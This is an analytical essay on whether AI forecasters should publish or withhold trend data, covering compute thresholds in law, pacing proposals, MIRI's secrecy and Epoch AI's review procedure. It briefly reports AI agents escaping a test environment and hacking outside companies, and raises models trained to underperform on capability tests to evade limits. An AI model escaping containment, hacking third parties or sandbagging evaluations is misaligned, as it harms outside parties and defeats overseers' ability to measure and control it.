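This defeats the argument for restraint when a single objection is enough to block publication. It doesn't defeat the argument for a majority vote, which treats mistakenly publishing and mistakenly withholding alike. A veto could still make sense if mistakenly publishing would do much more harm than mistakenly withholding, for example if the work revealed a dangerous training method. For a routine update to a compute trend, a veto would probably block too much.

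### Pressure to conform

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that society already discourages people from acting alone, through loyalty, fear of punishment and the loss of funding or promotion. It cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who did great good against the wishes of many around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. But they suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

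The objection holds when a community is already too cautious. If all five groups underestimate the value of publishing by 0.83, they behave exactly as if they had adopted the higher threshold. If they then adopted the threshold too, they would leave a result worth +1 unpublished 23% of the time. Jaime Sevilla complained in 2022 that the AI safety community had become too reluctant to discuss AI progress openly, which implies that this bias existed. It is hard to tell whether it still does, since nobody can count the forecasts that people decided not to publish. The amount published since suggests that any remaining reluctance is weak, at least for timelines and compute data.

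Pressure to conform can also undermine the vote that is supposed to replace unilateral action, because people who copy each other's opinions make the same mistakes. One commenter on the post suggests that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A forecaster could then argue openly that a result is safe to publish and still wait for the others to agree before publishing. This is good advice if disagreement carries no penalty, but it is hard to follow if the voters also control the forecaster's funding.

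### Actors with different goals

The model's most doubtful assumption is that everyone who could publish has the same goal. A developer may publish a scaling result to attract staff or investors, even if it expects the result to speed up a dangerous race. Only a rule or a different incentive will stop it, because asking it to allow for error won't help when it hasn't misjudged the common good.

A forecaster who finds that three companies have kept a result private also can't be sure why. They may consider it dangerous, or they may have competitive reasons, as OpenAI partly did for withholding GPT-4's details. Competitive reasons give the forecaster no reason to defer. The companies could also outvote forecasters who want to tell regulators something the companies would rather hide. As another commenter on the post notes, many of the officials who didn't leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved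 in what the papers revealed.

Some forecasters want AI development to slow down and others would welcome faster progress, so averaging their estimates would combine answers to different questions. This defeats the case for deferring to the whole field, but a forecaster still has reason to defer to people who share their aims and have seen the same evidence. That may leave only two or three groups, and for two groups the best threshold in the model is 0.54.

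## Public trend data in regulation and coordination

Whether a result is worth publishing depends partly on who will use it. Defenders of trend research often say that governments need it. Training compute is a good test case for that claim because legislators have written compute figures into law.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One counts operations from the model's design and training data, and the other estimates them from the chips used and how long they ran.

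In the first method, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply this by three, because training also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. That makes six operations per parameter per token. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

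6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method uses the formula

compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues suggested 30% for large language models. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time for Llama 3.1 405B, on Nvidia chips with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. That gives 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.4 × 10^25 at 40%. The first method's answer lies between these two figures.

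Llama is an easy case because Meta disclosed so much. For a model like GPT-4, outsiders have to guess the number of chips from press reports and the training time from release dates. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* notes that the hardware method typically needs several assumptions, which make the result less certain. Suppose an analyst thinks a company used 50,000 to 100,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 40% utilisation. None of these ranges is very wide, but the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest.

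### Thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses 10^26, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

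Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one. If Meta had kept the details secret and outsiders could estimate the compute only to within a factor of three, their range would have been 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. They could still have been confident that the European rules applied, but they couldn't have ruled out the American ones.

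Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud company can help check it without seeing the model's design. It also correlates with cost, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small companies.

### Did legislators rely on Epoch AI?

The European Commission uses Epoch AI's work, but official documents don't show that this work determined the AI Act's 10^25 training compute threshold. The Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cites Epoch AI for the claim that a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros to train, but gives no source for the choice of 10^25. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write only that legislators "likely" chose the number to capture models as capable as the best of the time. The public record probably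 contains no clear explanation if the Commission's own advisers had to guess.

Epoch AI's part in applying the law is much better documented. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote the study with three co-authors, and the study's charts of compute growth and model performance come from Epoch AI. The European Commission (2025) reports that the study and five others came from a pool of experts whose work informed its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines appeared in July 2025 and include an annex on training compute.

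However, the Commission has not followed the study's main recommendation, to raise the threshold to 10^26. Erben and colleagues thought that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Epoch AI has likewise warned that regulators will have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

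Erben and colleagues also suggest that a threshold could follow the frontier automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. But if the Grok 4 estimate is accurate only to within a factor of three, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. An error in a public database could change which companies the law covers, so a regulator using this rule would need the developer's own figure.

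There is less evidence about how the American threshold was chosen. Biden's executive order includes no explanation of its compute threshold, which was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. Whoever chose it presumably had some estimate of the largest training runs, possibly from Epoch AI, the best-known public source, but this is an inference.

### Reports that governments read

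Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report makes no policy recommendations. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it attributes recent progress partly to exponential growth in computing power since 2012. Epoch AI is among the report's sources for such trends.

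Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models but warns that the list is selected by hand and is not a census. This matters for policy because a company that publishes little may be missing from the list. When several official and academic reports repeat a figure from one research group, readers may also mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

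The UK AI Security Institute depends less on outside data because developers let it test their models, in some cases before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew mainly on its own tests of more than 30 models. For example, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Governments without such an institute have to rely more on public data.

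### Why rivals might need common knowledge

Public measurements could also help rivals agree to slow down. To agree, each rival has to know how fast AI is advancing and that the others know it too.

Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3, racing at 2 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. A developer that thinks its rival will slow down with probability q expects 3q from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it will slow down only if q is above two-thirds.

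Suppose an evaluator finds that a dangerous ability is close and warns both companies privately. Each believes the warning but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other received and believed it. Even if every convinced company would slow down, the expected value of slowing down is 1.8, which is less than the 2 from racing. Both companies therefore keep racing, although both know about the danger and would prefer to stop. If the evaluator publishes the finding, each company can see that the other has read it, and q may rise above two-thirds.

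Publication makes an agreement possible here but doesn't guarantee one, since a company that still expects its rival to race should race too. The evaluator could also create common knowledge without publishing, by briefing both companies in the same room.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so shared knowledge of the danger can't by itself make them slow down. That takes an outside penalty, or a continuing relationship in which each can respond when the other speeds up. Both require someone to measure each company's pace. But in the race models, closely matched rivals may take fewer precautions when they learn how close they are.

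### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

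*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter's text. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

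Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. An early count found 546 names from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google DeepMind (about 2%). The letter created some common knowledge, because researchers who had worried privately could now see how many people at rival companies shared their concern.

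Public trend data doesn't seem to have prompted it. Anthropic, for instance, pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve AI. But several signatories wanted more information made public. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for greater transparency about frontier training, the use of models inside companies and the pace of progress, though he added that transparency alone wouldn't solve an international race.

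*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had already proposed preparing to stop AI development without yet stopping it. Its "off switch" meant the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the state laws in New York, Illinois and California went further than the letter. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for governments, and to let third parties verify it.

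### What an agreement would have to measure

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the most detailed answer so far, with four options for American regulation. The table compares these options with the data outsiders can already see.

| Proposal | What someone would have to measure | What public data shows |
|---|---|---|
| A pause, with all compute serving outside customers | How each company divides its compute | Rough totals of chips, but little about their use |
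| Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | The same division, plus the abilities of internal models | Test scores of released models |
| AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months ago | When training ended and which models do research work | Release dates |
| A monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe | The risk, as independent assessors judge it | Some test results and past incidents |

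The most important data is inside the companies, so the proposals rely on auditors with access similar to an employee's. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking the effect of its proposed compute limits with a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many test scores into one number. This measure would include private tests and apply to unreleased models. A company might train a model to do badly on these tests to avoid stricter limits, so auditors would have to look for signs of that.

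The risk limit would require extremely precise risk estimates. In the example given, three companies each run a 1% monthly risk of an irreversible AI takeover for 18 months, which adds up to about a 42% chance. If assessors mistook a monthly risk of 2% for 1%, the actual chance would be about 66%.

Alaga and Schuett propose a simpler trigger in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and pause when a model fails. Other developers would need to learn that a model had failed, but not its full scores or how its developer had trained it.

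Public forecasts would help most with timing. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly when AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. A government that expects the earlier date has little time to train auditors. It would also want to know how long it could slow down before a foreign rival caught up. The project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China copies so much from them. Compute data is too coarse to settle such questions. When compute grows fivefold a year, an estimate accurate to within a factor of three could be off by about eight months of growth.

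### Secrecy and the weakening link with capability

Outsiders have found it harder to make estimates as developers publish less. Erben and colleagues noted that of the companies with new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it allocated compute. They based much of their own guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees.

Chip supply is easier to follow than individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, includes an estimate that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Such figures indicate how much computing power the industry is adding, but not how much of it any company uses to train its next model.

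Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, even when the figure is accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, but probably used less training compute. OpenAI appears to have done this by putting more of its effort into training the model after the initial stage of learning from text. An agreement that capped training compute at GPT-4.5's level would not have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-5.

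The preamble to the European Union's AI Act calls for thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation between capability and compute from the initial stage of training has weakened. Models can now improve by using more compute when they answer questions, or by learning from data that other models generate. Still, they consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release. Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

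The weaker link between compute and performance also makes cheating harder to detect. The study suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That could expose a company that hides a large training run, but it would also cast suspicion on one that has found a better method. As methods improve, the second explanation becomes more common, and an honest developer may have to disclose its method to the regulator to clear itself.

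### Maps of data centres

Data centres are hard to hide, so researchers can use satellite images, planning documents and power connections to estimate how much computing a site will hold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres for OpenAI, had 0.3 gigawatts operating in Abilene, Texas, with six more American sites under construction. Epoch AI forecast that Stargate would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

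A regulator could use such a map to work out who can train a model above a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators consider keeping a database of large computing clusters and their owners for this purpose. The parties to an international agreement would need such a database even more, since a country could cheat by using computing power that the others don't know about.

The same map could help a saboteur choose a target by showing which site matters most, where its power comes from and when it will start operating. This is a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, and partly an attention hazard because most of the facts are already public but scattered.

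How much a map of data centres helps someone depends on who they are. A major power has its own satellites and analysts, so it probably learns little. A small extremist group gains more, because assembling and checking the data would take skills it may not have. Local opponents of data centres also gain, though most want to influence planning decisions, which is a legitimate use. No attack on a data centre has been publicly traced to a research group's map, but the maps are new and the sites are becoming more valuable.

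Publishers could reduce the danger by leaving out exact locations, and policymakers would lose only a little. For most purposes, a legislator needs a company's total capacity and its rate of growth, not the location of a substation. Exact locations let other researchers check an estimate, but a publisher could share them on request. Removing a location after publication could draw attention to it, as cutting a sentence from the Smyth Report did.

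### Could developers report privately instead?

European law already relies largely on confidential reporting. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and must give regulators technical documents on request. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but need not include how much compute each one used.

Confidential reporting is better than public estimates for enforcing a threshold because it gives the regulator the developer's own number without revealing it to competitors. Confidentiality matters most for early warnings. Erben and colleagues recommend that a company first notify the regulator when it finalises its compute allocation, typically three or four weeks before training begins. If regulators published these notices, every rival would learn who was about to start a large training run.

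Regulators still need to check confidential figures, and public estimates can help. If a developer declares 8 × 10^25 FLOP but outside evidence suggests 3 × 10^26, the regulator has reason to question the declaration. Erben and colleagues would require developers to calculate compute by both standard methods, which would make inconsistencies easier to spot, and would protect employees who report violations. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

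Private reports to a regulator do not by themselves create common knowledge among rivals. Within one country, an auditor could solve this by announcing whether each company had kept to an agreed limit. The announcement would reveal much less than a compute figure or a test score, and it may be enough for companies that want to slow down together. It would also spare them from exchanging sensitive information directly and risking a breach of competition law. When he signed the July letter, OpenAI's Geoff Penington mentioned antitrust as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown.

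Secret reports help voters less, because voters cannot judge a government's decision about the pace of AI without knowing something about that pace. A regulator could meet part of this need by publishing totals after a delay, such as the number of training runs in the previous six months that exceeded each power of ten of compute. Independent researchers could then test their estimates against these totals, and companies would reveal little about their current plans.

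Agreements between countries are harder, because the United States and China have no regulator that both trust. Cold War arms control shows that rivals can check each other without publishing much. Under the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But a satellite image of a data centre shows roughly how much power it can use, not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the buildings.

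## Warnings whose reasons are withheld

Some people who warn that dangerous AI is near share their reasons with almost nobody, because they think the reasons would help developers build it. Their claims therefore get less outside scrutiny than those of a company that reports privately to a regulator, which can inspect the company's records. Listeners struggle to decide how seriously to take such a warning, because it would sound much the same whether the person giving it had noticed something important, made a mistake or wanted funding.

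### What a warning is worth without its reasons

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is near. If it is near, an expert will say so 90% of the time. If it isn't, the expert will give the same warning 30% of the time, out of error or self-interest. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

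Now suppose the expert has to publish reasons that others can check. Critics would expose many bad arguments, so experts would be more careful, and the rate of false warnings might fall to 5%. The same calculation then gives 67%.

But this assumes that experts who must give their reasons still speak up 90% of the time when the danger is real. Some would keep quiet to avoid publishing a dangerous reason. If that halved the rate of true warnings to 45%, a warning would leave the listener only 50% confident that the danger is real, and silence would be less reassuring.

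| Chance of a warning if the danger is near | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after silence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the expert nearly always warns of danger, so the warning carries no information.

Whether 25% is enough to act on depends on what a precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm is worth taking at any probability above 20%. One that costs $3 million and would prevent the same harm needs a probability above 60%. An unexplained warning can therefore justify cheap precautions but not expensive ones.

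### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The best-known policy of withholding AI safety research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly.

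MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and Soares could not predict where the answers would lead. He illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A theory of safe AI might resemble either one, and MIRI could need a long time to find out which.

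Soares also thought secrecy would help his researchers think. He reported that many of them shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, and that they said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Secrecy would also save them the time they spent explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders, few of whom seemed to find the ideas useful. This evidence is the researchers' own impressions, and Soares said he was describing his beliefs without trying to persuade every rational reader.

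He expected the costs to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, and would get less feedback from other scientists. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised other concerns. One was planning a dissertation on a related subject and worried about duplicating work MIRI had already done in private. Another pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years would want to prepare by reading its current work. A third argued that independent teams can catch each other's mistakes, which suggests that duplicated work isn't entirely wasted, though this only helps if the teams eventually compare results.

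MIRI's nondisclosure policy covered research results. It didn't require MIRI to hide its reasons for expecting AGI by a certain date, and Soares wrote openly that his colleagues disagreed about timelines. A researcher who withholds a theorem isn't asking outsiders to believe anything, but a forecaster who announces a date and withholds the reasons wants people to act on a claim they can't examine. The two kinds of secrecy overlap when the forecast is based on an unpublished result.

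Soares noted that his worry about helping developers mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence them. Similarly, a forecaster who expects AGI within three years from methods that companies already use probably has little to teach those companies. Secrecy is easier to defend when a forecast depends on an idea that developers haven't had.

Even MIRI's secrecy about research required some trust. Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could justify trusting the successors it builds. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." One forum commenter believed him without seeing the solution, but a reader who didn't already trust MIRI had no way to check his claim.

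### What MIRI has said since

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision would at least generate data about the consequences of secrecy. Some data came two years later, when MIRI said in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling back the new research. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

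It is hard to tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure, because Clark's experiment had no control group and MIRI did not publish most of the data. Ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly. An outside critic might have found the fatal problem sooner, or might have wasted the researchers' time.

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans, and said that candid communication was generally a good default. The move towards candor makes sense, because a government is unlikely to stop a whole industry for reasons it can't examine.

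MIRI's old policy of keeping its research private came up again in December 2025, during its first fundraiser in six years. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and their costs. The commenter understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards, and thought this a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that this exaggerated the role of secrecy. The employee said that MIRI had closed its research years earlier because of such hazards, but that the lack of a full list had more to do with wanting the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one.

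The employee also thought the research push had been "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. They said MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances seemed well calibrated, which would mean that about 30% of the projects it gave a 30% chance succeeded. A donor could easily check this from a dated list of the estimates, but MIRI doesn't seem to have published one.

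### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised keeping the reasons for AI timelines secret in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret so that nobody could use them to build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it.

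Taylor argued that the need for money pushes predictions towards early dates, often without the forecaster noticing. She did not think most people with short timelines were consciously lying. One of her examples was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project, which he founded, 1.3 billion euros by Taylor's account, and no such simulation appeared. Another example was Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of 1982. Some American computer scientists later admitted in private that colleagues might have overstated the threat from Japan to get more government support for their own research.

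She also reported that a well-regarded person working on AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments. The person thought that getting people to think the arguments through might speed up AI. If sceptics follow such advice, the public hears a confident conclusion and no criticism of it.

In the terms of the earlier example, Taylor was arguing that the rate of false warnings is high. Commenters answered that many researchers had reasons to favor longer timelines. Those who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding were wary of hype, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had said publicly that AGI was far off. Several commenters also objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a "scam".

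Six years later, a commenter who had largely agreed with Taylor wrote that AI's promoters had been right in 2019 to call it underrated. This assessment weakens the suspicion that optimists were merely raising money. It doesn't show that anyone's secret reasons were good, because people can be right by luck, and a 2019 forecast of AGI within 20 years still has until 2039 to come true.

### The dispute over discretion

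A MIRI employee, writing in the comments in a personal capacity, defended discretion. If someone expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would fit together neatly, explaining this in public makes it more likely that somebody will combine them. The employee admitted that staying quiet may keep that person from learning that the combination has already been tried and doesn't work. Private discussion could still reveal this, though it reaches fewer people.

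Another commenter described four costs of having so little good public discussion:

- Safety researchers are more likely to plan around a mistaken forecast, because nobody has corrected it.
- They waste effort working out the same arguments separately, and deciding whom to trust.
- People find it harder to coordinate when they don't know what others believe and why.
- Outsiders, including other AI researchers, take the field less seriously.

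The same commenter argued that disclosure is less dangerous when the reasons are likely to be wrong, as they usually are in forecasts about AI. If a proposed route to AGI has a one in five chance of working, publishing it is roughly a fifth as dangerous as publishing one that certainly works. The MIRI employee mostly agreed. But a mistaken argument can still attract investment, so some danger remains.

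Someone else worried about an honest expert who knows something dangerous. If listeners demand her reasons, she must either reveal them or lose some of her reputation for behaving responsibly. She might also avoid thinking about dangerous subjects, a problem MIRI had tried to solve with closed retreats.

Taylor accepted that some technical details should stay secret but thought it unwise to keep strategy secret. She suggested that Alice could argue from historical or hypothetical cases, or show her reasons to Carol, whom Alice and the listener both trust. Taylor thought Alice should lose some reputation if she refused to do any of this.

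Taylor's argument is stronger, because Alice can usually give people something to check without publishing the dangerous part. In the rare case where she can't, the outcome may be unfair to her. But a listener who stops at 25% is going as far as the limited evidence allows, not calling her a liar.

### Ways to make secret reasons more believable

Carol could help a good deal. If she would endorse 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, her endorsement would raise the listener's estimate from 25% to 60%. If she shares Alice's assumptions and would endorse 70% of unsound ones, it would raise the estimate only to 30%. One commenter doubted that generally trusted reviewers exist, since people often trust someone like Carol only because they have met her. Taylor replied that only the two sides involved need to trust the reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute can review some warnings about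 unreleased models, because it has tested several such models itself.

Bets are an easier way to test whether forecasters believe their warnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought the chance of disaster was at least 50%. But doubling over 13 years is equivalent to about 5.5% annual interest, so someone who only wanted a loan might have taken the same deal. A larger stake would be more convincing, but even a ruinous one would show only that the forecaster is sincere.

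A forecaster can also commit to an argument without revealing it by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can practically recover the argument from the hash or write a different text that produces the same hash. When the forecaster releases the argument years later, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. The physicists' 1939 plan to send papers to journals that would delay printing them would have served a similar purpose.

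Listeners can't judge an argument from its hash, so the estimate stays at 25% until the forecaster reveals the argument. A hash can also mislead people later, because someone who commits to ten different predictions, each with an independent 10% chance of being right, has a 65% chance of getting at least one right and could reveal only that one. Forecasters can prevent the suspicion that they are doing this by listing all their commitments in one place and promising to reveal every one by a fixed date.

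Opened commitments would add to a track record, which is better evidence. Suppose a listener considers a forecaster equally likely to be good (right 70% of the time) or poor (right 40% of the time). If seven of the forecaster's first ten predictions are right, the chance that the forecaster is good rises to 86%. But AGI arrives at most once, so the record has to come from shorter-term questions, such as how models will score on a test next year. Skill at answering those may not carry over to predicting AGI.

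Finally, a forecaster can publish a conclusion without the argument behind it. The commenter who listed the costs of secrecy suggested giving a full probability distribution and saying how much of it rests on private technical reasons and how much on public evidence such as historical base rates. MIRI did part of this when it reported an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers. The median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years, the mean was 14.6, and one outlier said 52. Readers can see how much the researchers disagreed and compare the estimates with what happens, but they can't check the reasoning for mistakes.

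Publishing only a conclusion doesn't always keep the reasons for it secret. According to one commenter, the Soviets saw that the official economic case for the Space Shuttle didn't add up, assumed that the Americans had a secret use in mind, and built a copy. There was no such use, but if there had been, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could set off a similar search among developers, especially if the forecaster mentions that the reasons are too dangerous to publish. Withholding the reasons keeps the instructions from readers, but the date alone can still attract investors, so the attention hazard remains.

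### Two warnings from inside AI companies

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would reach the "High" level in biology. Outsiders could read its definition of that level and watch how it classified the next models. The following month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High as a precaution, saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because OpenAI made the classification itself and without such evidence, outsiders could confirm that it had acted on its warning but not that the model had the predicted capability.

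They could also ask the released product biology questions, although its safeguards would block many of the answers that mattered most. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the hazardous parts of its tests. It also had a commercial interest in seeming to have powerful models, though the warning committed it to expensive safeguards. An independent reviewer with access to the model before OpenAI added those safeguards could have given the public more information than any bet or hash.

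The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is harder to assess. Outsiders could check who had signed, and the signatures and company endorsements are good evidence that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. To judge whether they are right, an outsider would need to see how much research the companies' internal models can do without help, but Anthropic's published work on the subject relies on the company's own measurements.

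Two independent experts with the error rates in the earlier example would raise a listener's estimate from 10% to 50%. But colleagues who see the same internal results tend to make correlated errors, so more than 1,200 signatures may provide only as much evidence as a few independent opinions. The signatories do have some credibility because many of them would probably lose money if AI development slowed down.

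They also asked for relatively little. A government that thinks there is a 25% chance they are right could reasonably pay to develop tools for slowing AI down, but it should insist on seeing the companies' internal results before using those tools to halt an industry.

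## What forecasting organisations publish, edit and hold back

Few organisations have kept their work as private as MIRI did. Most AI forecasters publish nearly everything and hold back an occasional question, draft or result. They rarely announce what they have held back, so the evidence comes from a few written rules and staff members' answers to questions.

### Epoch AI's right to object

In *Making sense of AI*, a page about its mission, Epoch AI commits to publishing all its research by default and being open about how it reached its conclusions. It wants its work to be useful to people "from governments to entrepreneurs", a range that includes readers who might slow AI down and others who might speed it up. The page doesn't describe a procedure for handling results that could be dangerous.

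Epoch had a procedure in 2022 for deciding what to publish, which Jaime Sevilla explained in reply to a question from the commenter ofer. Staff told their colleagues before publishing a paper or blog post, and any of them could object. The staff then discussed the objection, and didn't publish if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately, case by case. It is unclear whether Epoch still works this way.

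An objection started a discussion and was not a veto, so one pessimist could not block a paper alone. The rule's main strength was that several people looked for problems. Suppose each of Epoch's seven founding members had a 20% chance of noticing a real hazard. The chance that at least one of them noticed it would be

1 − 0.8^7 ≈ 79%

If each of the seven colleagues also raised a false alarm about 2% of harmless papers, the team would have to discuss about 13% of those papers, which is a small burden. But colleagues with similar training tend to miss the same things, so the team's actual chance of catching a hazard would be lower than 79%.

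Someone then asked how often staff had objected. Epoch replied that there had been three in-depth conversations about particular products, none of which had led to a substantive change. However, Epoch had decided at least three times to drop a project or edit information out of an article, because of considerations like "we may not want to call attention about this topic".

Most of the restraint therefore seems to have happened before the formal procedure began. A researcher who drops an idea early never announces a paper for colleagues to object to, so counting objections would understate Epoch's caution. The reply didn't name the topics because that would have drawn attention to them. Outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were right, or tell whether Epoch gave up an entire project or only a paragraph.

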